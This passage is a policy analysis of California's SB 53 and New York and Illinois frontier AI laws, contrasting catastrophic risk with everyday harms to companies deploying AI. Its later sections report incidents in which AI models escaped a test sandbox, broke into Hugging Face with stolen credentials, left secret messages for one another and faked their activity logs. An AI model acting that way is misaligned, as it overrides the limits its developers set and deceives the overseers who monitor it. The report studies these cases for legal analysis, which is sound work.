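# Catastrophic risk and everyday harm in AI regulation: what frontier safety laws leave open for companies that deploy AI

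## Who builds AI, who deploys it, and which laws reach them

AI regulation in the United States deals with two broad kinds of harm. Catastrophic risk is the chance that a highly capable AI system contributes to mass casualties or to destruction on a billion-dollar scale, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Everyday harm comes from ordinary use, such as when a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants because of their age, a chatbot misstates what an insurance policy covers, or an advertisement reproduces an artist's drawing. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier safety laws, which address catastrophic risk and place duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. Most companies that use AI don't train models. They rent access to them or buy finished products, and the rules that matter most to them are scattered across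 discrimination and consumer statutes, copyright law, the judge-made law of negligence, and their contracts with suppliers.

Which of these rules reach a company depends on what it does with a model.

### From the model to the people it affects

An AI product usually starts from a general-purpose model, a program that learns from large amounts of text, images or other data and can do many different tasks. Training produces the weights, a long list of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The company that trains the model and makes it available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is the developer. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and rent out the model, charging customers a fee to send it requests over the internet.

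An integrator builds a product on someone else's model and sells it. For example, a software firm might rent a model, write instructions for scoring job applications, add a recruiting dashboard and sell the product to employers. An employer that uses the product is a deployer, meaning a company or public body that uses an AI system in its own work. The job applicants have no say in how the product is built or used.

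Statutes use these words differently. California's SB 53, the first of the frontier safety laws, defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Under this definition, OpenAI deploys a model when it offers it to customers, but an employer that only uses the model does not deploy it.

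Real supply chains are more complicated than this line of three companies. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents to trace who supplies whom. They began with 36 model providers and ended with about 9,700 organisations, including chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers and application builders. The map misses some links because private deals leave no public document. They call the result a network because one company often holds several roles, as OpenAI does when it both trains models and runs a chatbot, and because material also flows back up the chain, as when what users type can help improve the next model. They warn that when many organisations produce a system jointly, responsibility for it fragments.

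### What each company can see and control

In the recruiting example, the developer chose the training data, ran the tests and can alter or withdraw the model. The integrator controls the instructions and the scoring scheme. The employer decides which vacancies to use the product for, what score counts as a pass and whether a person reads the applications that fail. Each knows its own part fairly well but knows little about the others.

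The employer can see the model's inputs and outputs, but it usually cannot inspect the training data or the weights. Its recruiters would learn little from the weights anyway, since they are billions of numbers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on how much they make public. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The 2025 edition changed many indicators and added companies, so the low average is better evidence than the size of the fall. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, and companies that sell mainly to businesses disclosed considerably more than the rest. A deployer that cares about disclosure can therefore choose a developer that discloses more. A large enough customer may also get more information under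 a confidentiality agreement than the public gets.

A California law separate from SB 53 already requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, according to the digest of SB 53 by CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks state legislation. The documentation helps with some questions, but an employer will not learn from it whether the model marks down people over fifty.

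Even if the employer notices such a pattern, it will have trouble finding the cause. Developers and integrators steer models with system prompts, which are standing instructions that the end user does not see. Each company along the supply chain can add its own. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that a company that finds its system biased cannot tell whether the bias comes from its own prompt, an earlier one, or the two in combination. The underlying problem is that a company sees only a short way along its own supply chain, which researchers call the "accountability horizon".

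The same problem arises when a company has to explain a single rejection. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers a company that must give a reason for each prediction but relies on other companies' models. It can't examine their workings directly, as it could with its own model, so it has to build its explanation from those its suppliers provide, and errors in those carry over into its own. An applicant who asks why the tool turned them down may get a fluent answer that has little to do with what the model computed.

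The developer also sees little of how deployers use its model. Anthropic has studied how people use its own coding tool by having a model read and classify session transcripts, then checking the classifications against automatically recorded data such as whether lines of code changed. With the recruiting tool, however, requests arrive through the integrator's software, and the developer could learn at most that an application went in and a score came back. Only the employer's records show whether it hired the person and how the rejected applicants compare with the successful ones. A developer that has published its weights for download may not see even the requests.

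*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a business using AI may not know of the risks it is supposed to manage, because suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, and sometimes do not realise that they have created a risk. The paper proposes that the business using the system remain primarily responsible, with suppliers sharing responsibility according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This standard seems fair but is hard to apply, because somebody has to establish who knew what, and the evidence is spread across the supply chain.

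### Two families of law

Frontier safety laws apply to companies that train models above a compute threshold, a set amount of calculation used in training. California's threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, and later rounds of training count towards the total. The heaviest duties fall on developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York adopted California's definitions when it amended its RAISE Act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports the same two thresholds in Illinois. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

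Very few companies are large enough to fall under frontier safety laws. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Broadly, covered companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risk and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by outsiders, as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. California's legislature kept its law narrow deliberately, writing into SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

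The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong note, backslashN (2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic that this count includes the later rounds of training, which SB 53 also counts. So one of the most capable models a customer can rent may not be a "frontier model" in law. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions.

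The other family of laws governs ordinary use of AI, and it is much larger and less tidy. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislatures, counted 1,102 AI-related bills in the 2025 sessions. Only a dozen were AI safety bills like SB 53. Another 33 were broad consumer protection bills resembling Colorado's law on automated decisions about people, and 320 dealt with deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic images, sound or video. Wharton's *SB 53* reports that 38 states enacted more than 100 AI-related laws in the year around SB 53's signing, most of them on consumer protection and bias.

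Many of these rules do not mention AI but can still apply to it. Discrimination law covers an employer that uses software to discriminate. Under negligence law, which courts have developed case by case, a company that fails to take reasonable care can owe compensation to the person it injures. Copyright law protects a photograph whether a rival copies it by hand or by machine.

Contracts then shift the cost between companies. The most important term is the indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's legal losses. If an integrator indemnifies an employer against discrimination claims and an applicant sues the employer and wins, the integrator reimburses the employer, but the applicant's rights don't change. How well an indemnity protects the employer depends on its wording and on whether the integrator has the money to pay.

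According to Wharton's analysis, companies below the frontier laws' thresholds will face pressure from investors, customers and supply contracts to produce similar risk paperwork, so some of the practices those laws require may spread down the supply chain without a statute requiring it. State laws in both families are also open to preemption, which means they lose their force if Congress validly forbids states to regulate the subject. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules, reports that in March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light national framework that would preempt state AI laws. How much of each family would be displaced depends on how Congress words the ban.

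### An insurer with three AI systems

A hypothetical insurer with 2,000 staff sells home and car policies and hires people in several states, including California, Colorado, Illinois and New York. It has never trained an AI model but is about to launch three AI systems.

The personnel department will screen job applicants with a vendor's tool. The vendor is an integrator, meaning that it rents a frontier model and adds its own instructions and scoring scheme. The model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and its developer has revenue well over $500 million, so the frontier safety laws apply to that developer in full. The tool scores every application, and recruiters read from the highest score down, rarely reaching the bottom of the list.

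Customers will put their questions to a chatbot that explains cover and premiums but does not decide claims. The insurer's own programmers built it without a vendor, using a model rented directly from a developer, and gave it the company's policy documents.

The marketing team will make advertisements with a text and image generator, on an ordinary business subscription, and publish them online.

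Before launch the insurer's lawyer has a list of questions to get through.

| System | Question | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant screening | What did the vendor and the developer test for, and will they hand over the results? | Missing information |
| Applicant screening | Can the insurer give a rejected applicant a true reason? | Missing information |
| Applicant screening | Will anyone warn the insurer when the model or the vendor's instructions change? | Missing information |
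| Applicant screening | If the tool disfavours older applicants, who owes them compensation: the insurer, the vendor or the developer? | Liability |
| Applicant screening | Does the vendor offer an indemnity, up to what sum, and could it pay? | Liability |
| Chatbot | If the chatbot tells a customer that a policy covers flood damage and it does not, must the insurer pay? | Liability |
| Chatbot | What does the developer keep of what customers type, and does it train on it? | Missing information |
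| Chatbot | Must the insurer tell customers that a machine wrote the answer? | Provenance |
| Advertisements | Did the generator's developer have the right to train on other people's pictures and text? | Copyright |
| Advertisements | If an image closely resembles an artist's work, who has infringed, and who pays? | Copyright and liability |
| Advertisements | Can the insurer stop a competitor from copying its advertisement? | Copyright |
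| Advertisements | Must the advertisement carry a label or a hidden mark, and will the mark survive editing? | Provenance |

Provenance here means information about where a piece of content came from and whether AI made or changed it.

A good place for the lawyer to start is the missing information, because several of the other answers depend on it. It is hard to judge what an indemnity against copyright claims should cover without some idea of what the generator was trained on. It is also hard to argue that the insurer took reasonable care over the hiring tool if nobody there has read the tool's test results. The insurer can at least read the instructions its own programmers wrote for the chatbot, but it has to ask the vendor about the hiring tool, and the vendor may have to ask the developer.

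## What frontier safety laws count as a catastrophe

The developer whose model runs inside the insurer's hiring tool must comply fully with the frontier safety laws. Nearly everything in those laws depends on a definition of catastrophic risk that California wrote into SB 53 and that New York and Illinois followed. That definition therefore largely determines whether the laws also address the ways the hiring tool could go wrong.

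### The parts of the definition

In the copy of SB 53 that AGORA holds, a catastrophic risk is one that is "foreseeable and material" and comes from a frontier developer's building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model. The developer's activity has to contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All of that harm has to come from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

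- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or its user.

The statute does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal use, a risk is foreseeable if a sensible developer could have anticipated it, and material if it is large enough to affect a decision. The statute attaches no probability to either word, so two developers could read the same test results and disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $2 billion cyberattack qualifies. Because the definition concerns risk, a catastrophic risk can exist before anyone is harmed.

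Material contribution is a fairly loose causal test. A model that supplied the missing laboratory steps may have contributed materially even though a person chose to release the pathogen. An earlier version of New York's bill was stricter. It required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor", according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The amended version drops both phrases.

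Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries meet the threshold. The figure fell while the bill was in the legislature, from more than 100 deaths in a California Assembly analysis earlier in 2025 to 50 in another Assembly analysis by September. The statute includes no explanation for the threshold it sets.

The only financial loss that counts is damage to property. Property can be intangible, so destroyed data probably counts, but a fall in a company's share price is expressly excluded. Lost wages and wasted time are hard to describe as damage to property.

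SB 53 also leaves "single incident" undefined. A self-spreading program that disables hospitals in ten states over one weekend looks like one incident, but bad decisions about ten thousand unrelated people over a year do not, even if the same flaw in the same model caused them all. The single-incident requirement stops anyone from adding small harms together to reach the threshold.

Oddly, the definition assumes that a person is doing the harm with the model's help when weapons are involved, but requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight for cyberattacks and the listed crimes. A billion-dollar cyberattack therefore seems to fall outside the definition if a gang directs the model step by step, but falls inside it if the gang gives the model a target and leaves it to act alone.

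The definition has three exclusions. The first is for information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which is roughly the statute's term for a general-purpose model. This exclusion covers the contents of a chemistry textbook, but it less clearly covers a weapons manual that a model assembles from a hundred scattered papers, since there may be no comparable manual elsewhere. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially.

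### Incidents that developers must report

SB 53 separately defines four kinds of events that a developer must report to the state. It calls them critical safety incidents.

| Event | Harm that must already have happened |
|---|---|
| Someone gets into a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from it |
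| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour | None, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

Stolen weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if someone is injured, though one person is enough, far fewer than 50. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the theft would not be a critical safety incident. Only the deception trigger can provide a warning before anyone is hurt.

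A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also submit reports. SB 53 exempts all of these reports from California's public records law, so the public cannot read them. The office will publish an anonymised summary every year, starting January 1, 2027.

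### Duties and penalties

SB 53 has two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A large frontier developer also has more than $500 million in revenue, counting its affiliates.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework covers ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects model weights, and how it manages the risk from models it uses only internally. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they release a model. They must also send the Office of Emergency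 Services a summary of any such assessment of internal use, by default every three months.

The company largely decides what goes into its framework. Gluck points out that neither California nor New York explicitly requires any particular test. The law requires a developer to follow whatever framework it has written, so a developer with a demanding framework has more ways to break the law than one with a vague framework.

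The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

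Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who is eligible for its special whistleblower protections. The criticism is a strong one, because an engineer who notices something alarming while working on an unrelated product gets none of them. That engineer still has some protection, since SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower statute, including the right of other employees to report violations of SB 53 itself.

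Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that clause.

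SB 53 does not give people harmed by a model a claim for compensation. They keep any claims they already have, because under the act's terms its duties add to those in other laws and do not limit existing remedies.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk but requires faster incident reporting. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. Reports go to the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in New York. Gluck's comparison dates from January, before the amendment became law, so details may have changed.

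New York also makes large frontier developers register by filing a statement that names their owners and contact people. They must renew it every two years and pay a share of what the programme costs the state. The fine for operating without a current statement is $1,000 a day. Fines for other violations are up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. New York's regulator can make its own rules, whereas in California a state department can only recommend changes to the law's main definitions. But RAISE has no whistleblower protections, exempts accredited universities doing academic research, and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

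Illinois put its emergency management and homeland security agency in charge of SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. According to KPMG's comparison of the three state laws, the agency consults the attorney general. KPMG describes critical safety incidents in California's terms: access to model weights that results in death or injury, a catastrophic risk that materialises, or a model that deceives its developer.

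The most important difference in Illinois is the annual outside audit, which begins in 2028. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments and has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Annual audits directly address that objection, but they do not widen what the law covers, since the auditor still examines how the company manages catastrophic risk.

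### A hiring tool, a death, a settlement and a break-in

Suppose the insurer's vendor sells its hiring tool widely, and over a year the tool scores 100,000 applicants and systematically marks down the older ones. The risk is foreseeable, since biased hiring software is a familiar problem, and it is probably material. Whether the developer contributed materially depends on whether the bias comes from its model or from the vendor's instructions. If every applicant lost $10,000 in pay, the total would be $1 billion, but pay from a job someone never got is hardly "property". It is also hard to see 100,000 separate scores as a single incident.

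A determined lawyer could dispute most of that, but not the list of conduct. Discrimination would fall outside the list even if the tool scored a hundred times as many applicants, because discrimination is not a weapon, a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes, and a tool that scores people as its user intends has not evaded anyone's control.

Suppose a chatbot encourages a distressed user towards suicide, and the user dies. The case doesn't qualify as a catastrophic risk because the threshold is more than 50 deaths. If 51 people died after separate conversations, the single-incident requirement would still be an obstacle. The conduct also fits poorly, because California treats encouraging a suicide as a separate crime from murder, and that crime isn't on the list.

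The case is closer under the definition of a critical safety incident, which requires only one death for loss of control. The statute doesn't define loss of control, so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that encourages self-harm after its developer trained it never to do so. The legislature's findings mention loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks, which suggests that it had in mind something more serious than a chatbot breaking its rules. But the loss-of-control trigger, unlike the deception trigger, doesn't mention catastrophic risk, which supports a wider reading. The narrower reading is probably right, though an attorney general could reasonably argue for the wider one. If that argument won, the developer would have to report the incident confidentially to the state, and a large developer that failed to report it might face a penalty. The family would still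 need another law to get compensation.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries is above the billion-dollar mark, but the copying does not meet the definition of a catastrophe. The definition requires an incident in which a frontier model itself does something on the list, and here people at the company obtained the books to train models. The size of the settlement also does not measure damage to property, although copyright is intangible property and the authors might say that copying had damaged it. Because the copying involved a great many books, it is also hard to treat as a single incident, as the definition requires.

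The break-ins of 2026 are much harder to classify. That summer, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. It kept them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment whose only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials, among other means, to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after inferring that it might hold the test answers. Hugging Face detected and shut down the campaign, which took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

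The break-in meets several parts of the definition of catastrophic risk. The models carried out a cyberattack without being told to, they evaded their developer's control, and the break-in was one connected event. It doesn't meet the harm requirement, since accounts of it report no injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The attack may still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, because models that can do this to a software company might do it to a hospital network. That matters for OpenAI's safety framework, which has to address models that circumvent oversight during internal use, and for the summaries of internal risk assessments that OpenAI sends to the state.

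It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in as a critical safety incident. Nobody was hurt, so deception is the only reporting trigger that could still apply. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

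The exclusion is narrower than that. It covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking. In late August, after Snow had spoken, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation into what the models had done. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents also left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the people who monitor them.

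If so, the exclusion doesn't settle the matter, which then depends on whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Office of Emergency Services could reasonably answer that agents cheating on a test are far from causing 50 deaths. It has told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation of the hack may produce a firmer answer.

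An earlier case at Anthropic fits the exclusion better because the model was asked to escape. In April a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back, though according to KQED the model went beyond the challenge and built itself a route to the wider internet. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters tied OpenAI agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

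### Capable models below the compute threshold

The duty to report any of these incidents applies only to frontier models. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it, so whether the state learns of a break-in can depend on how much computing was used to train the model, as well as on what the model did.

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold, even some that advanced the frontier. This is therefore awkward for all three state laws. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it foresaw that models below the threshold might become dangerous and wrote that more legislation might then be needed. But it expected the danger to come from smaller companies or from models behind the frontier, and did not describe a leading company whose best models fall below the threshold.

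The statute counts computing operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and any other material modification, but a model can still fall below the threshold. If a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the model is not a frontier model. Another 2 × 10^25 operations would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and make it one. Anthropic has already counted its later training, so its models below the threshold remain below it.

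Developers often use a large model to write training examples for a smaller one, and SB 53 does not mention the computing this takes. If that computing doesn't count toward the threshold, a small model can gain much of a large one's ability while staying under it. The insurer's vendor would not become a frontier developer if it added a little training to a rented frontier model, because the definition is based on how much computing the company itself has used or intends to use.

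A company that releases a model below the compute threshold can still be a frontier developer, because one frontier model is enough to qualify. Kaplan's "most" implies that some Claude models are above the threshold, so Anthropic's whistleblower duties continue whatever the size of its next release. But the framework, the transparency report and the incident reports all concern frontier models, so SB 53 requires none of them for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. A risk from that model is also not a "catastrophic risk" under the main definition, even if the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The whistleblower chapter has its own definition of the term, which covers foundation models and has no compute threshold. An Anthropic employee could therefore have legal protection for reporting a danger that the company has no duty to report.

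Counting operations is still useful because a developer can estimate the total before training starts and so know which rules will apply. A test of what a model can do comes later, and the result depends on who runs it and how hard they try. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computing, so the models that fall below any fixed threshold will become more capable each year.

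The statute tells the Department of Technology to consider three things in its yearly recommendation on the definition: how early a developer can know that it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Counting operations is a simple test that developers can apply early, but outsiders can't easily verify the result because they have no direct way to see how much computing a company used. The legislature would have to pass any change the department recommends.

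### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and there are no official figures yet on how it is working. The first anonymised summaries of incident reports and whistleblower reports are due in January 2027. Mission Local reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee that held the August hearing, said there that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Most of the public evidence comes from disputes over OpenAI's releases.

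In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were for models able to act on their own over long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure the ability, so it relied on substitute tests. It is difficult to catch a company breaking a rule when the company wrote the rule and chose the tests that decide whether it applies.

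The accusation in September was simpler. In May OpenAI published a framework under which it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, counts at least three violations. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It published assessments of these models under a different internal document, its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control.

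The text of SB 53 seems to favour the Midas Project here. Large developers must publish summaries of the assessments they conduct under their required framework, and failing to follow that framework is itself a violation. OpenAI might answer that its two documents belong together, and that the one it published in May only explains how existing practices meet legal requirements. Only the attorney general can take the dispute to court.

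Policy researchers have mostly judged the law by what it lets the state find out. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose what supports them, and the government checks. They call the law a critical first step and say California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort incoming incident information. They also conclude that the state needs stronger means of evaluating models and must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case makes that conclusion hard to dispute. The statute gives California few ways to check what companies disclose, since it provides confidential summaries and the power to sue but no auditor.

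*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, is more favorable to light regulation. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The record so far gives this view some support. A rule drafted in 2025 to require particular tests might already be out of date, whereas the duty to publish a framework gave outsiders a document they could compare with OpenAI's conduct within months. The record also shows that much depends on whether someone enforces the commitment after a watchdog finds that a company's conduct doesn't match it.

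In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations on November 18 that include baseline safety standards for all AI developers, independent testing during training and deployment, wider incident reporting, and a power for the state to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation.

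## Why the frontier laws leave everyday harm out

California's first attempt at a frontier safety law was much tougher than SB 53, but it also left out everyday harm. The political fight of 2024 and 2025 changed how much these laws require of developers far more than which harms they cover.

### SB 1047 and the objections to it

State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. An outside auditor would have checked compliance each year. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm",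 which roughly meant mass casualties or $500 million in damage from the kinds of conduct that SB 53 later listed.

Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued for damages as well as penalties. A penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% after that. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million and then $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. SB 1047 would also have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability under the act to a customer in return for access to the model, so a developer could not have used its standard terms to make the insurer pay for the developer's own violations. An applicant whom the hiring tool wrongly rejected would have gained nothing, because the developer's duties concerned critical harm and the right to sue over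 them belonged to the attorney general.

California Democrats in Congress objected to this narrowness. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 that the bill was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as misinformation, discrimination and the displacement of workers (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On August 15 Lofgren and seven colleagues repeated the complaint in a request that Governor Newsom veto the bill. They added that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). The word "hypothetical" fits less well since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, although that attack came nowhere near causing mass casualties.

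In an August 19 letter to the speaker of the state Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) asked for a targeted approach to real harms such as scams and nonconsensual pornography. But they also supported the bill's whistleblower protections and welcomed its public reporting requirements, both of which became central to SB 53.

Industry groups, by contrast, objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse", in a coalition letter posted that month by the technology trade association NetChoice (2024).

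Wiener had already answered Lofgren on August 11, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Wiener explained that Congress often combines proposals on a subject into one large package, but California's legislature usually weighs bills one by one and rarely expects any of them to solve a whole problem. Wiener listed nine other pending AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes, election deception and automated decisions, and noted that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those. Wiener also rejected the word "existential", because the bill was about engineered pathogens and attacks on the power grid or the banks. In a later interview for The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, Wiener called the eight members' argument "bad-faith whataboutism".

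Wiener was right on the procedural point, and it is a good answer to the charge that California was neglecting present harm, but a bill protects nobody while it is pending. AB 2930, the bill most relevant to the insurer's hiring tool, would have required developers and users of automated decision tools to assess the tools' impact. Similar bills have done badly since.

### The veto and the California Report

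Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) faulted the bill for not considering whether a system is "deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Newsom wrote that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, while smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Newsom still agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

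Taken literally, Newsom's veto message called for a law that takes deployment into account. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not do that either. A developer has the same duties under it whether a hospital or a greeting-card company uses the model, and its compute threshold is the same as in SB 1047. The two bills differ in how demanding the duties are. Newsom could reply that other statutes deal with deployment, and Roll Call reports that he signed 17 AI statutes in the 2024 session. Still, the objections to liability explain the final form of SB 53 better than the complaint about deployment does.

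After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach that combined public disclosure with whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting adverse events. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues dealt mainly with frontier models because they understood that to be the governor's request, and they set aside AI's effects on jobs and the environment and many specific kinds of misuse. The study had therefore largely excluded everyday harm before its recommendations reached the legislature.

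Even so, the recommendations were broader than the law that followed. Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to be more open about how they acquire data and how their models affect people downstream, as well as about safety and security. They proposed adverse event reporting to learn what harms arise once many companies use a model, and mentioned the number of users as a possible threshold. SB 53 requires reports on only four kinds of critical incident. If the legislature had followed the study more closely, it could have required a developer to report complaints that a hiring tool built on its model was marking down older applicants.

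Wiener revised SB 53 to fit the study (Tran, 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*). Most of the industry lobbied against the new bill, but some opponents of SB 1047 praised it, including the venture investor Martin Casado and the former White House adviser Dean Ball. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, found that the frontier bills New York and Michigan were considering in 2025 made the same shift from liability toward transparency, and they attribute the shift partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

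Copyright, by contrast, is missing because states have very little power over it. Section 301 of the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, so California probably could not give illustrators a new right to payment when a developer trains on their drawings. The state can make developers disclose their training data, and it can protect things that copyright does not cover. AB 1836, one of the bills on Wiener's list, dealt with digital replicas of a dead celebrity's voice or likeness, for example. Even a state legislature that wanted a single statute for every AI harm would have had to leave the main copyright questions to Congress and the federal courts.

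### The argument for separate laws

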